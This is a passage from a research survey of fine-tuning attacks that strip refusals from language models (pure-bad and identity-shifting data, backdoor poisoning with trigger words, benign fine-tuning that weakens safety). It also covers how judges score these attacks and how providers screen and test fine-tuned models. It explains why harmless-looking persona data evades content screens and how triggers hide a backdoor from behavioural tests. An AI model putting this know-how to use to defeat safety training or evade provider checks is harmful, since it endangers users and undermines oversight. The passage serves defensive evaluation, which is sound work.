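Hsu and colleagues' list of refusal phrases includes obvious apologies, but also "Hello!", "OpenAI" and "illegal". Their keyword rule can therefore miss real successes as well as count false ones. For example, it counts a response as a refusal if the model supplies dangerous instructions and adds that they are illegal.

Most of the successes in one of the paper's own results seem to be false. Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on Alpaca, a set of about 50,000 ordinary instruction examples, had a reported success rate of 86.67 per cent, close to that of the pure-bad attack. But its mean harmfulness score was only 2.25. Since the lowest possible score is 1, at most 31 per cent of the answers can have scored 5, the score for full compliance. Most of the answers that the keyword rule counted as successes therefore can't have complied fully.

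By the same arithmetic, the pure-bad attack's mean score of 4.66 on Llama-2 implies that between 66 and 91.5 per cent of the answers scored 5. That range includes the harmfulness rate of about 80 per cent that Qi and colleagues measured in 2023. A change of scoring rule could therefore explain the whole rise from about 80 to nearly 96 per cent between the two papers, even if the attack grew no stronger.

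Another problem with the Alpaca figure is that the success rate and the mean harmfulness score may rest on different sets of requests. Hsu and colleagues give four success rates for Alpaca training, with and without defences: 86.67, 80, 83.33 and 6.67 per cent. All four are multiples of one thirtieth, as expected from a test with 30 requests but very unlikely from one with 330. The mean harmfulness score can't come from 30 requests, because 30 whole-number scores can't average 2.25. The limit of 31 per cent still holds for the answers that the judge scored, but the gap between the measures is less exact than it looks.

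In *Safety at One Shot*, the same Llama-2 model had a mean harmfulness score of 2.45 after training on a harmless database task, slightly above the 2.25 after Alpaca, but a success rate of just 15.4 per cent. This paper counts successes with the HarmBench test suite's classifier, a model trained to label answers as harmful or not. It also takes its harmfulness scores and success rates from different sets of requests, so the two papers' results aren't perfectly comparable. Still, models with similar harmfulness scores can have success rates of 15 or 87 per cent depending on the rule for counting successes.

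The scoring rule affects the measured rate even for a model that nobody has attacked. The HarmBench classifier marked Llama-3.1-8B's answers as harmful for 1.5 per cent of requests, while GPT-5-mini, the judge that Yoon and colleagues used, marked them as harmful for 11.33 per cent. Their judge gives a one-word verdict on whether the answer attempts to help in a way that would promote the user's harmful intention, so a vague attempt can count. Yoon and colleagues also drew five random answers per request instead of always taking the most probable one, which gives a model more chances to produce a harmful answer.

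*Attack via Overfitting* sets a stricter standard. Its judge prompt separates answers that merely sound compliant from answers with usable detail, and a rating above 3 counts as a success. But some of the identity-shifting results don't fit that rule. For Llama-2, the paper gives a success rate of 50.00 per cent and a mean score of 2.02. If half the answers scored 4 or 5 and the rest at least 1, the mean would be at least 2.5. Counting a 3 as a success would make the Llama-2 figures possible, but not the GPT-4o figures, which are a mean of 3.15 and a success rate of only 11.15 per cent. With whole-number scores, no single cut-off fits both. The pure-bad results in the same paper don't have this problem, so they deserve more trust than the identity-shifting ones.

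Hu and colleagues' "harmful score" is the percentage of answers that a moderation model flags as harmful, not a rating from 1 to 5. The moderation model was released alongside BeaverTails, a public collection of safety data that also supplied their harmful training pairs and 1,000 test requests. The test therefore measures how well the attack carries over to new requests similar to the training ones, which is easier than carrying over to requests that someone else wrote for another purpose.

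### How researchers check a judge

Researchers usually check a judge by having people grade some of the same answers, as Qi and colleagues did with GPT-4. In that check, people and GPT-4 agreed much more closely on whether an answer was harmful than on its exact score, which is a reason to prefer yes-or-no rules to rules that count only a score of 5.

Yoon and colleagues had two people judge 288 answers, half labelled harmful and half not, across ten categories of harm. GPT-5-mini agreed with one person on 82.3 per cent of the answers and with the other on 81.2 per cent, while the two people agreed with each other on only 76.0 per cent. The team concludes that GPT-5-mini is a reliable judge, and it is reliable by the standard of human agreement. But if two people disagree about nearly a quarter of the answers, a success rate in the middle of the scale has no precise true value.

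The labels used to balance the sample probably came from the judge. If so, guessing would produce 50 per cent agreement, and Cohen's kappa is about 0.65 with one person and 0.62 with the other. Both are lower than the 0.792 that Qi and colleagues got for GPT-4 on the same kind of yes-or-no decision, though with different answers and graders.

Judge errors do not affect all success rates equally. Suppose a judge wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless answers and misses a share *m* of the harmful ones. If the true rate is *p*, the measured rate will be

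p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

If scoring counts 10 per cent of successful attacks as failures and 10 per cent of failed attacks as successes, a true success rate of 95 per cent is measured as 86 per cent, 50 per cent stays at 50, and 20 per cent is measured as 26. These errors pull results towards 50 per cent and make two attacks look more alike than they are.

Scoring errors probably occur mostly on partial answers, warnings followed by general advice, and answers that begin well and then go off topic. Several models' near-zero success rates before fine-tuning show that judges rarely mistake a plain refusal for a harmful answer, and full compliance should be almost as easy to recognise. A model that has lost nearly all its refusals produces few ambiguous answers, so its success rate is fairly reliable. A different judge could substantially change the weaker identity-shifting results.

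### What a success is worth

None of the scoring rules checks whether harmful instructions would work, and a judge model may rate a confident but wrong answer as highly as a correct one. Tests of general ability give some indirect evidence of how much the fine-tuned model can still do.

Hsu and colleagues ran MT-Bench before and after the pure-bad attack. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the score fell from 6.31 to 4.54 with LoRA and to 4.33 with full fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 Turbo had lost only about half a point in 2023. A fall of nearly two points on a ten-point scale suggests that the attack did more than remove refusals, and that some of the harmful answers counted in the 95.76 per cent success rate were lower in quality than the original model could have written.

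The size of the drop is uncertain because MT-Bench scores vary between teams. *Safety at One Shot* reports 7.16 for the same unmodified Llama-2 model, a difference of 0.85 before any training. The MT-Bench judge also gives higher scores to full, well-organised answers. The pure-bad pairs come from conversations in which people tried to provoke a model, and a model that picks up their conversational style could score lower even if it has lost no knowledge.

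Llama-3's MT-Bench score rose from 5.18 to 5.85 after the pure-bad attack, even with the much higher learning rate. Training on 100 harmful pairs is unlikely to have made the model more capable. The original Llama-3 also scored more than a point below the older Llama-2, which suggests that the way the team ran the test contributed to the low starting score.

Yoon and colleagues measured how identity-shifting affected four closed models' scores on maths problems, following precise instructions and graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o's score fell only slightly on maths, from 86.28 to 84.91 per cent, and on following instructions, from 91.13 to 89.81. GPT-4.1 lost about six points on both. The small GPT-4.1-nano fell from 82.49 to 1.67 per cent on maths. Two other attacks with harmless data, which the team trained with the same settings, lowered its maths score to 2.12 and 1.44 per cent,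 so the obedient persona is unlikely to be the cause. The training was probably too aggressive for such a small model.

GPT-4o's score on the science questions fell from 33.33 to 8.00 per cent. The questions have four options, so random guessing would get about 25 per cent. A model that scores far below that has probably stopped giving its answers in a format the test can process. It may still be able to answer as well as before, and an attacker who reads the answers directly might not notice the difference.

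A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without an ability score. If GPT-4.1-nano can no longer solve school maths problems, a harmful answer from it is probably of little use, however the judge scores it. The results for GPT-4o are more worrying in this respect, because any loss of refusals came with little loss of general ability.

### Which differences are larger than the noise

Some of the noise in success rates comes from the limited number of test requests. With 100 requests, as in *LoX*, a measured rate of 50 per cent has a standard error of 5 percentage points. With 330 requests and a rate near 95 per cent, the standard error is just over one point. Rates also differ slightly between tables in the same paper. Hsu and colleagues list the success rate for the untouched Llama-3 as 7.27 per cent in one comparison and 6.36 per cent in another, a difference of three answers.

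Retraining adds far more variation. For identity-shifting on undefended models, *LoX* reports standard deviations across three runs of 6.0 and 7.5 points for two versions of Llama-2, and 13.9 and 34.3 points for two versions of Mistral. One Mistral run ended at 0 per cent, which on its own would have suggested that the model was immune to the attack. The order of the examples may contribute to this variation, because with ten examples and batches of five, a different shuffle changes which examples share a batch.

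Yoon and colleagues report much smaller margins, about one point, but these appear to describe repeated answers from a model trained once, so they don't show what a second training run would have produced. The 40-point gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning in that study is probably too large to be chance, given the spread on Llama models in *LoX*. But it isn't good evidence of a general advantage for LoRA, because the 2023 results point slightly the other way. Hsu and colleagues found that LoRA and full fine-tuning differed by a single answer out of 330 for the pure-bad attack on Llama-2.

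*Safety at One Shot* has the fairest comparison of the two attacks, using 100 examples and the same classifier for both. The pure-bad attack scores 11.0 points higher on Llama-3.1, 16.7 on Mistral and 8.5 on Qwen2.5. These gaps are several times the error from the limited number of requests, but they are not clearly larger than the variation between training runs, and the paper gives only one figure per setting. The pure-bad attack leads on all three models, but if the two attacks were equally strong, one of them would still lead on all three one time in four.

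*Attack via Overfitting* finds much larger gaps, with the pure-bad attack ahead by 46 to 88 points on all ten models, which noise can't explain. The result shows that harmful pairs work better than the shuffled version of the identity data, but the inconsistent identity-shifting scores make the exact size of the gap doubtful.

On Llama-2, the results go the other way. Identity-shifting beat the pure-bad attack by 21 points in *LoX*, and beat the ten-pair version of that attack by 22 points in a 2023 study. Both studies used the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and counted an answer as a success only if it got the top score of 5. Identity-shifting data teaches the model to open willingly and then carry out the task fully, so it might produce more complete answers, and therefore more 5s, without reducing refusals more than the pure-bad attack does. Grading the same answers with a yes-or-no classifier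 would test this. The pure-bad figure in *LoX* also comes from a single run, so part of that gap could be luck.

The attacks differ most clearly in how consistent their results are. In Hsu and colleagues, *Safety at One Shot* and *Attack via Overfitting*, 17 pure-bad results on undefended models all fall between 94.85 and 98.85 per cent. Only *LoX* reports a much lower one. Identity-shifting results range from 0 to just over 90 per cent, and vary widely even when the model, data and settings stay the same.

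An attacker who has the weights can reduce the effect of that variation by repeating the run and keeping the best model, since a run on ten examples takes a few dozen updates at most. The three Mistral runs in *LoX* average 37 per cent, but this attacker would have kept the one that reached 68 per cent. A customer of a fine-tuning service would have to pay for each attempt and get the data past the provider's checks again.

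## Data screening at commercial fine-tuning services

A fine-tuning provider can screen a customer's data before training on it and reject bad files. OpenAI screened uploads in 2023, but as far as Qi and colleagues could tell, its checks caught neither attack. The researchers ran their training examples through other moderation tools to find out whether better screening would have helped.

### The 2023 screening tests

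The team screened the 100 requests and 100 answers of the pure-bad dataset separately, using OpenAI's public moderation tool and two toxicity classifiers, Perspective and Detoxify. OpenAI's tool flagged 17 per cent of the requests and 21 per cent of the answers. Perspective flagged 4 and 17 per cent, and Detoxify 6 and 27 per cent.

The screen that OpenAI applied to uploaded training data flagged none of the 100 pairs, although its public tool flagged 21 of the answers. That many flags should be enough to make a provider look at the rest of the file, so even a tool that misses most harmful answers could still catch the dataset. Qi and colleagues suggest that OpenAI had set the screen to flag data much less readily than its public tool. A provider has a commercial reason to do so, since false alarms turn away honest customers.

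GPT-4 did far better as the judge, giving all 100 pairs the top harmfulness score, so the technology to catch this dataset existed in 2023. It is less clear how practical a GPT-4 screen would have been, because a test on harmful pairs alone can't measure how often the judge would flag harmless data.

Neither the screening tools nor GPT-4 flagged any identity-shifting examples. A more accurate classifier of the same kind would not have flagged them either, because it would still check each example for harmful content. Pure-bad data contains such content, but every exchange in identity-shifting data is harmless by itself. The damage comes from how training on the examples changes the model, which checking them individually does not reveal.

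A provider could look for other warning signs, such as a persona that demands obedience, but personas are common in legitimate data. The sample file in Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, for example, contains ten short exchanges that give a model a name and a sarcastic manner, so a ban on personas would block it. A narrower rule against the published persona would catch copies of the 2023 dataset, but Qi and colleagues expected attackers to respond to each new filter with new data. Later studies, including the survey by Li and colleagues, have found that content screening alone is insufficient.

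Qi and colleagues disclosed their results to OpenAI before publication and described continuing discussions about making fine-tuning safer. OpenAI's current guide describes a safety test for fine-tuned models, but it doesn't give the date the test was introduced or mention the disclosure, so any link between the test and the disclosure is a guess.

### Which models customers can still tune

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages between May 2026 and January 2027. On July 2, it stopped accepting jobs from organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and their fine-tuned versions shut down on January 14, 2027, about a week after OpenAI stops taking new jobs. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all three, but its fine-tuning guide doesn't list that model.

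Microsoft sells access to many of the same models and has kept fine-tuning open for longer. In February 2026, it announced on its Foundry blog that it was extending training on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini for existing customers (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). Later papers measured very different identity-shifting rates on the closed models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Once OpenAI's own service closes, Microsoft's may be the only place where anyone can repeat those runs.

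Google lets customers tune Gemini models, and one example in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* uses Gemini 3.5 Flash. The table shows the main text models from each provider's most recent available list.

| Provider | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, for active existing customers | – |
| Microsoft (May 2026) | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, the GPT-4.1 family, o4-mini, GPT-5 in private preview | Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 32B, Ministral 3B, gpt-oss-20b |
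| AWS (July 2026) | Amazon Nova models, Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 |
| Google Cloud (2026) | Gemini models | Llama 3 and Llama 4 models, GLM 4.7 Flash |

The pure-bad and identity-shifting attacks both train a model to copy target answers, so they cannot be used in their original form on some models in the table. Microsoft offers GPT-5 and o4-mini only with reinforcement fine-tuning, which has no target answers and instead uses a grader to reward the model's own answers.

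Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, is the only Claude model that Amazon offers for fine-tuning. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced that customers could fine-tune it from July of that year. Anthropic has since released much stronger models. The models OpenAI offers for fine-tuning are also well behind its newest ones. A successful attack on one of these older models would therefore give the attacker a less capable model than the provider's best.

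Screening matters most for the closed models, since attackers can train open-weight ones without using a service at all.

### Checks and rules at each provider

According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, the company's fine-tuning service first scans the training data for four categories of harmful content and fails the job if it finds any above a set severity. After training, it runs simulated conversations with the model and blocks deployment if the rate of harmful answers is above an acceptable level. Customers cannot change the thresholds, and they don't pay for a job that fails either check. The page covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.

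Microsoft's tuning guide sets a minimum of ten training examples but tells customers that so few will not noticeably influence a model's responses. That may be true when teaching a model a new task, but in the 2023 experiments, both ten-example attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo noticeably affected the model's refusals.

The safety section of OpenAI's guide deals only with the finished model, which OpenAI tests in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm, illicit advice and sensitive data. OpenAI also advises customers to run their own safety evaluations, because its test may not cover what matters for a particular use.

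Amazon's checks are less clear. In an April 2026 version of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS said it might run automated classifiers on the inputs and outputs of fine-tuned models. It also warned that a fine-tuning job could fail if automated tests found responses inconsistent with the model maker's policies, and that the customer might still have to pay. AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues* lists an error message for jobs with materials that tests flagged as potentially inconsistent with Anthropic's licence terms. An October 2026 version of the abuse page, published for AWS's European cloud, does not mention fine-tuned models, though AWS notes that its services may vary by region.

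Google Cloud describes an optional evaluation after training, in which the customer chooses what to measure. Its guide uses fluency as an example. This evaluation tests quality for the customer's benefit and does not show whether Google also checks for safety.

Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI publishes an error rate for its safety checks. The closest outside evidence is from research papers that report results for pure-bad and identity-shifting attacks on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, carried out through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Unless the researchers had a special arrangement, the checks did not stop every attack.

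Usage rules cover some of what the technical checks miss. AWS can ask customers to explain how they use its service and can suspend those who break its policies or don't reply. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, reads the AWS Service Terms as forbidding any attempt to circumvent a model's safety mechanisms, including through fine-tuning, but notes that they don't draw a precise line between this and permitted customization. On that reading, the rule would apply to identity-shifting data as much as to harmful pairs, because it depends on what the customer is trying to do. But a provider can enforce it only after something draws its attention to the customer.

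### Testing the finished model

The main alternatives to screening the data are to change how the model is trained or to test the model after fine-tuning. In 2023, Qi and colleagues recommended that providers send every fine-tuned model a broad set of harmful requests and refuse to release those that fail.

Testing the model after fine-tuning suits the identity-shifting attack much better than screening the data, because the attack's harm shows up in the model's answers. A data screen also can't measure how strongly a dataset will affect the model. The same ten identity-shifting examples did little to GPT-3.5 Turbo in three epochs but removed most of its refusals in ten. A screen that examines only the file would return the same result for both runs.

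The test does not need to be large to detect a change. If a model answers one harmful request in ten, the chance that it refuses all of 100 independent test requests is less than one in 30,000. The published attacks usually produce models that answer far more than one in ten.

It is hard to decide how many harmful answers a fine-tuned model may give, because ordinary fine-tuning also weakens refusals. One epoch on the harmless Alpaca data raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent. A strict threshold would block that model even though the customer had done nothing wrong. Blocking it could still be justified, since it would be unsafe for its users whatever the customer intended, but the customer would lose the work. A looser threshold would allow such models, but also models on which an attack had partly succeeded.

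The provider has to pay for all this testing. Having GPT-4 grade 330 answers from the attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo almost certainly cost Qi and colleagues more than training it on ten harmful pairs. The cost of a test depends on the number of requests, not the size of the customer's file, so testing adds proportionally more to the cost of small jobs. Services also save intermediate versions of a model during training, and each version that a customer can deploy needs its own test. When a customer pauses a job, for example, Microsoft makes the partly trained model available only after safety evaluations.

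A behavioural test can miss harmful behaviour that its requests don't trigger. Qi and colleagues built a backdoored version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had a harmfulness rate of 4.2 per cent on their ordinary test requests, eight more harmful answers out of 330 than the original model. With the trigger present, the rate was 63.3 per cent. A provider that doesn't know the trigger could easily pass such a model. The published identity-shifting and pure-bad attacks don't hide their effects in this way, so a behavioural test should catch most successful runs of either, but it is weaker against an attacker who expects to be tested.

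In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an AI agent the training dataset and access to the model before and after fine-tuning, and asked it for a risk score. They report that such an agent can detect harmful fine-tuning before deployment. Access to the original model should help because the agent can ask both versions the same question and see what the training changed. The agent can also base its questions on anything odd in the data.

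Auditing agents have their own weaknesses. For Anthropic's *AuditBench*, researchers trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, and measured how well an agent found these behaviours with 13 sets of tools. The most effective tools used a second model to write varied prompts for the model under test. Tools for examining a model's internal workings helped mainly with the easier cases, and agents often failed to use accurate evidence. This suggests that giving an agent more information doesn't guarantee a better audit, though the results don't directly measure performance on the two attacks.

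Other methods examine the model's internal states or weights instead of its answers. *CANARY* compares hidden states, the vectors a model computes while it reads text, before and after fine-tuning, and reports finding harmful training that had not yet shown up in the outputs. *Watch the Weights* compares the original and fine-tuned weights to find the directions in which they changed most, then monitors activity along those directions while the model is in use. A provider is well placed to do this because it holds both sets of weights. On backdoored models, the method stopped up to 100 per cent of attacks with a false-positive rate below 1.2 per cent. At a rate of 1 per cent, a service would still wrongly flag 10,000 of every million harmless requests.

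## How the two attacks compare with other ways of removing refusals

Users can also get harmful answers from an aligned chat model with a carefully worded prompt, and customers sometimes weaken a model's refusals by accident while training it for ordinary work. The table compares these routes with the two attacks by whether the method changes the weights, whether a person reading the training data would see harmful content, whether the effect requires a trigger in the input, and whether it lasts across conversations.

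| Method | Changes the weights? | Visibly harmful training data? | Needs a trigger? | Lasts across conversations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt jailbreak | No | No training data | Yes, the jailbreak text itself | No |
| Pure-bad attack and other harmful-data attacks | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Identity-shifting attack | Yes | No | Probably not, though the 2023 tests kept the persona prompt | Yes |
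| Benign fine-tuning | Yes | No | No | Yes, where it weakens refusals |
| Backdoor poisoning | Yes | Yes, in the 2023 version | Yes | Yes, but hidden until the trigger appears |

Fine-tuning has a lasting effect, but only on the copy of the model that was fine-tuned. A customer who attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service got a version with weakened refusals in every conversation, while other users' versions were unchanged.

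### Prompt jailbreaks and what training adds to them

A prompt jailbreak is an input worded to make a model answer a request that it would otherwise refuse. The identity-shifting attack uses ideas from two kinds of jailbreak, role-play and forced openings. Role-play gives the model a character who would answer the request. A forced opening makes the model begin its answer with words of agreement. Because the model generates each token based on the ones before it, a refusal is then less likely.

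Neither prompting trick changes the model's weights, so the user has to include it in every new conversation. The developer can also train the next version of the model to resist it. In 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted the persona prompt, but fine-tuning it on the same persona worked.

Forced openings can work better, but they still often fail. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, ended each AdvBench request with the start of an agreeable answer and left the system prompt empty. The original Llama 2-Chat models still refused 35 to 55 per cent of the requests, while the fine-tuned 7B and 70B versions refused none under the same conditions. The jailbreak was deliberately simple, and a stronger one might have narrowed the gap.

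Some closed models, including ones used in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min and colleagues, 2026), do not let users write the first words of the model's answer. Training also gets around this limit, because after identity-shifting the model writes the agreeable opening itself.

### Larger harmful-data attacks from 2023

Two other teams published pure-bad attacks in October 2023, the same month as Qi and colleagues. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, fine-tuned eight models from five organizations on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs written by language models. The models answered between 0 and 25.5 per cent of 200 harmful test questions before the attack, and between 98.0 and 99.5 per cent after it. The test questions were about illegal activity, hate speech and malware, which the training pairs did not cover. This was a harder test of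 generalization than the original pure-bad experiments, where the test requests were new but their subjects could overlap with the training data.

The training data consisted of single exchanges in English, but the attack also worked in other languages and over several turns. Attacked versions of Llama-2-13B-Chat and Baichuan 2-13B-Chat answered between 88.0 and 98.5 per cent of the questions when they were translated into Chinese and French. Of 30 conversations that began with an unsafe answer, 28 were still unsafe at the second turn, and slightly fewer at the third and fourth. Average scores on six tests of general ability changed by less than three points for every model.

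All this took very little training. The dataset was smaller than the batch size of 128, so each epoch was presumably a single update. If so, the 13-billion-parameter models received 15 updates, at a fifth of the learning rate that Qi and colleagues used.

Lermen and colleagues attacked a much larger model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, using LoRA and harmful pairs they had generated themselves. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful questions (95 per cent), and the attacked one refused 5 (0.6 per cent). Adding 103 questions about copyright, a subject missing from the training data, raised the attacked model's overall refusal rate to 1.9 per cent. This implies that it refused about 12 of the copyright questions, or roughly one in nine, so the attack extended to the new subject, but not completely.

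The work took one GPU and less than $200, and the model's scores on two tests of general ability rose by about one percentage point. But the team counted refusals, and a refusal count doesn't measure how harmful or useful the answers were.

Costs then fell quickly. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing the safety training from Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes for under $2.50 with standard methods, and in 30 minutes with newer ones. The attacker can then share the change as an adapter under 100 megabytes, which anyone can attach to their own copy of Llama 3. Stronger open models have since replaced the ones in these experiments, but pure-bad training has continued to work on newer Llama, Qwen and GPT models.

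### Ordinary data that weakens refusals

In 2023, Qi and colleagues also trained both of their models for one epoch on each of two public instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, without trying to weaken refusals. Both datasets still weakened them, Alpaca slightly more than Dolly. Malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were consistently the most vulnerable areas in both models. Qi and colleagues suggest that the safety training may have covered these areas less thoroughly, or that the pattern may come from the pretraining data.

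Benign fine-tuning may weaken refusals because the model forgets some of its safety training as it learns something else, or because training it to be more helpful works against its refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that benign fine-tuning disrupts a refusal-producing mechanism on the output side of the model.

Later experiments differ on how large these losses usually are. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reports large losses, while *Accidental Vulnerability* (Pandey, Simko and colleagues, 2025) reports very small ones. The table shows their results beside those from 2023. The three teams counted different things, so the rates are comparable only within each team's results.

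| Training data | Model | What the rate counts | Before | After | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Answers that score 5 | 5.5% | 31.8% | Qi and colleagues |
| Dolly | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Answers that score 5 | 4.5% | 23.9% | Qi and colleagues |
| Alpaca | Llama-2-7b-Chat | Answers that score 5 | 0.3% | 16.1% | Qi and colleagues |
| Dolly | Llama-2-7b-Chat | Answers that score 5 | 0.6% | 12.1% | Qi and colleagues |
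| Alpaca, 52,000 examples | The team's own aligned Llama-2-7B | Unsafe answers | 3.33% | 32.33% | Hsiung and colleagues |
| Dialogue summaries | The team's own aligned Llama-2-7B | Unsafe answers | 3.33% | 29.67% | Hsiung and colleagues |
| 100 Alpaca requests for lists | The team's own aligned Llama-2-7B | Unsafe answers | 3.33% | 69.67% | Hsiung and colleagues |
| Alpaca | Llama-3.1-8B | Successful jailbreaks | 18.8% | 20.4% | Pandey and colleagues |
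| Electrical engineering | Llama-3.1-8B | Successful jailbreaks | 18.8% | 20.0% | Pandey and colleagues |
| Law / cybersecurity | Llama-3.1-8B | Successful jailbreaks | 18.8% | 21.7 / 21.7% | Pandey and colleagues |

Most surprisingly, the 100 harmless list requests did more than twice as much damage as the 52,000 examples they came from. They also did slightly more than the pure-bad dataset, which led the same model to give unsafe answers to 64.00 per cent of requests. On a 13-billion-parameter version, the pure-bad data did slightly more damage, with a rate of 73.33 per cent compared with 67.67 per cent for the lists. The rates fit a test of 300 requests, so the gap was probably 17 answers each time. A 7B model that had never had safety training gave unsafe answers to 63.33 per cent of the requests, so by this measure either set of 100 examples undid the safety training entirely.

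Hsiung and colleagues suggest that a model overfits when its training examples closely resemble one another. But they had aligned these models themselves, with fewer than 8,000 safety examples, so a commercial model might be more resistant. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar selection of 100 Alpaca examples, also mostly lists, on newer models. On the usual scale from 1 to 5, the mean harmfulness score on AdvBench reached only 1.59 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.04 for Qwen3-4B.

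Pandey and colleagues ran three automated jailbreaks against each of their fine-tuned models. The ordinary datasets raised the average success rate by at most 2.9 percentage points, while two harmful datasets of about 5,000 examples each raised it by 23.7 and 42.9 points. The rates for individual jailbreaks are all multiples of one eightieth, which suggests that the team used 80 test requests. If so, the largest rise from any ordinary dataset was four answers. A rise that small could easily be chance, though the paper presents the legal and cybersecurity data as a source of added vulnerability.

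Differences in training may explain part of the disagreement. Pandey and colleagues stopped each run once the training loss had fallen to a fixed level, which may have kept the runs short. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that a higher learning rate and smaller batches generally made the damage from fine-tuning on Alpaca worse.

Maths data gives equally mixed results. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, substantially weakened safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, though less than harmful data did. Llama-3.2-3B still refused 97 per cent of AdvBench requests after Wang and colleagues trained it on 1,000 examples from the same set. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers 138 fine-tuned models of up to 32 billion parameters and finds that refusals weakened in some and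 held in others. Harmfulness could still be read from the models' hidden states.

The effect of an ordinary dataset on refusals therefore varies, and it can even depend on the examples a developer used for the original safety training. Hsiung and colleagues found that the rate of unsafe answers after fine-tuning was up to 10.33 percentage points higher when those examples resembled the fine-tuning data than when they did not.

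### Training on agent tasks

Companies also fine-tune models to act as agents that browse websites or run code. Hahm and colleagues trained five models on demonstrations of harmless coding tasks, then tested them on harmful ones. Each table cell gives the rates before and after training.

| Model | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks carried out | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.77 → 71.77% | 43.38 → 66.06% | 15.17 → 2.60% |
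| GLM-4-9B | 22.58 → 72.58% | 63.29 → 72.39% | 13.70 → 1.48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.16 → 85.48% | 58.33 → 86.02% | 6.02 → 3.10% |
| GPT-4o mini | 41.12 → 70.16% | 30.09 → 41.96% | 40.05 → 37.01% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50.80 → 83.87% | 50.23 → 77.82% | 19.86 → 3.15% |

All five models carried out more harmful tasks after training and refused fewer, but lost refusals explain only part of the change. GPT-4o mini's refusal rate fell by 3 points, while the share of harmful tasks it carried out rose by 12 points. It had also become much better at harmless tasks, so it probably just failed less often at the harmful ones. Llama-3.1 got no better at harmless tasks, so weaker refusals are a more likely explanation for its results.

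Hahm and colleagues also trained the three open models to use websites, and the results again varied by model. GLM-4 carried out 54.79 per cent of harmful web tasks after training, up from 20.55 per cent, yet its refusal rate stayed at 4.11 per cent. Llama-3.1's refusal rate fell from 26.03 to 6.85 per cent, and Qwen2.5's rose from 2.74 to 10.96 per cent.

Before this training, no model refused much more than 40 per cent of the harmful tasks in either setting. Chat models usually refuse nearly all plainly harmful requests, so there were fewer refusals for training on agent tasks to remove.

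### Backdoor poisoning

Attackers often plant a backdoor by poisoning, which *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) describes as injecting malicious samples into a training pipeline. In Qi and colleagues' 2023 version, the attacker controls the whole dataset.

Half of that dataset consisted of the 100 harmful pairs from the pure-bad attack, with the same three arbitrary words added to the end of every request. The other half consisted of 100 safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals. Fine-tuning on both halves taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests that included the three words and to refuse the rest.

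Without the three trigger words, the backdoored model's mean harmfulness score was 1.21, close to the original model's 1.13. Adding the words raised the score to 3.84 and the harmfulness rate from 4.2 to 63.3 per cent. The plain pure-bad attack had reached 91.8 per cent with the same number of harmful pairs, so hiding the effect also made the attack weaker.

The backdoor hides the model's behaviour, but half of the training examples still pair a harmful request with a compliant answer, so a screen that catches the pure-bad dataset should catch this one too. The identity-shifting data looks harmless, but the model trained on it complies openly when tested as Qi and colleagues tested it.

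### Where the boundaries blur

Identity-shifting differs from benign fine-tuning mainly in its purpose, which a provider has to guess. The list requests make the purpose harder to guess, because someone wrote them for ordinary use and they became an effective attack only when researchers selected them. A company whose product writes lists could upload the same 100 examples and get the same weakened model. Qi and colleagues warned in 2023 that attackers might look for entirely benign datasets that do the most damage.

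Some later attacks are hard to classify because they disguise harmful training data so that each example looks harmless when screened. Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations, is also hard to classify.

Researchers also disagree about whether jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks belong in the same class. Wang and Luan group jailbreaks, poisoning and harmful fine-tuning together because all three use data to make a model misbehave, but Li and colleagues exclude prompts from their definition of fine-tuning attacks. Identity-shifting resembles both kinds of attack, since its ideas come from jailbreaks and its lasting effect comes from training.

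On some newer models, even the results of identity-shifting hardly differ from those of benign fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues trained three small models on ordinary Alpaca data, identity-shifting data and openly harmful data, and measured the mean harmfulness score on AdvBench.

| Model | Ordinary data | Identity-shifting data | Harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.04 | 1.26 | 4.74 |
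| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.13 | 1.00 | 4.64 |
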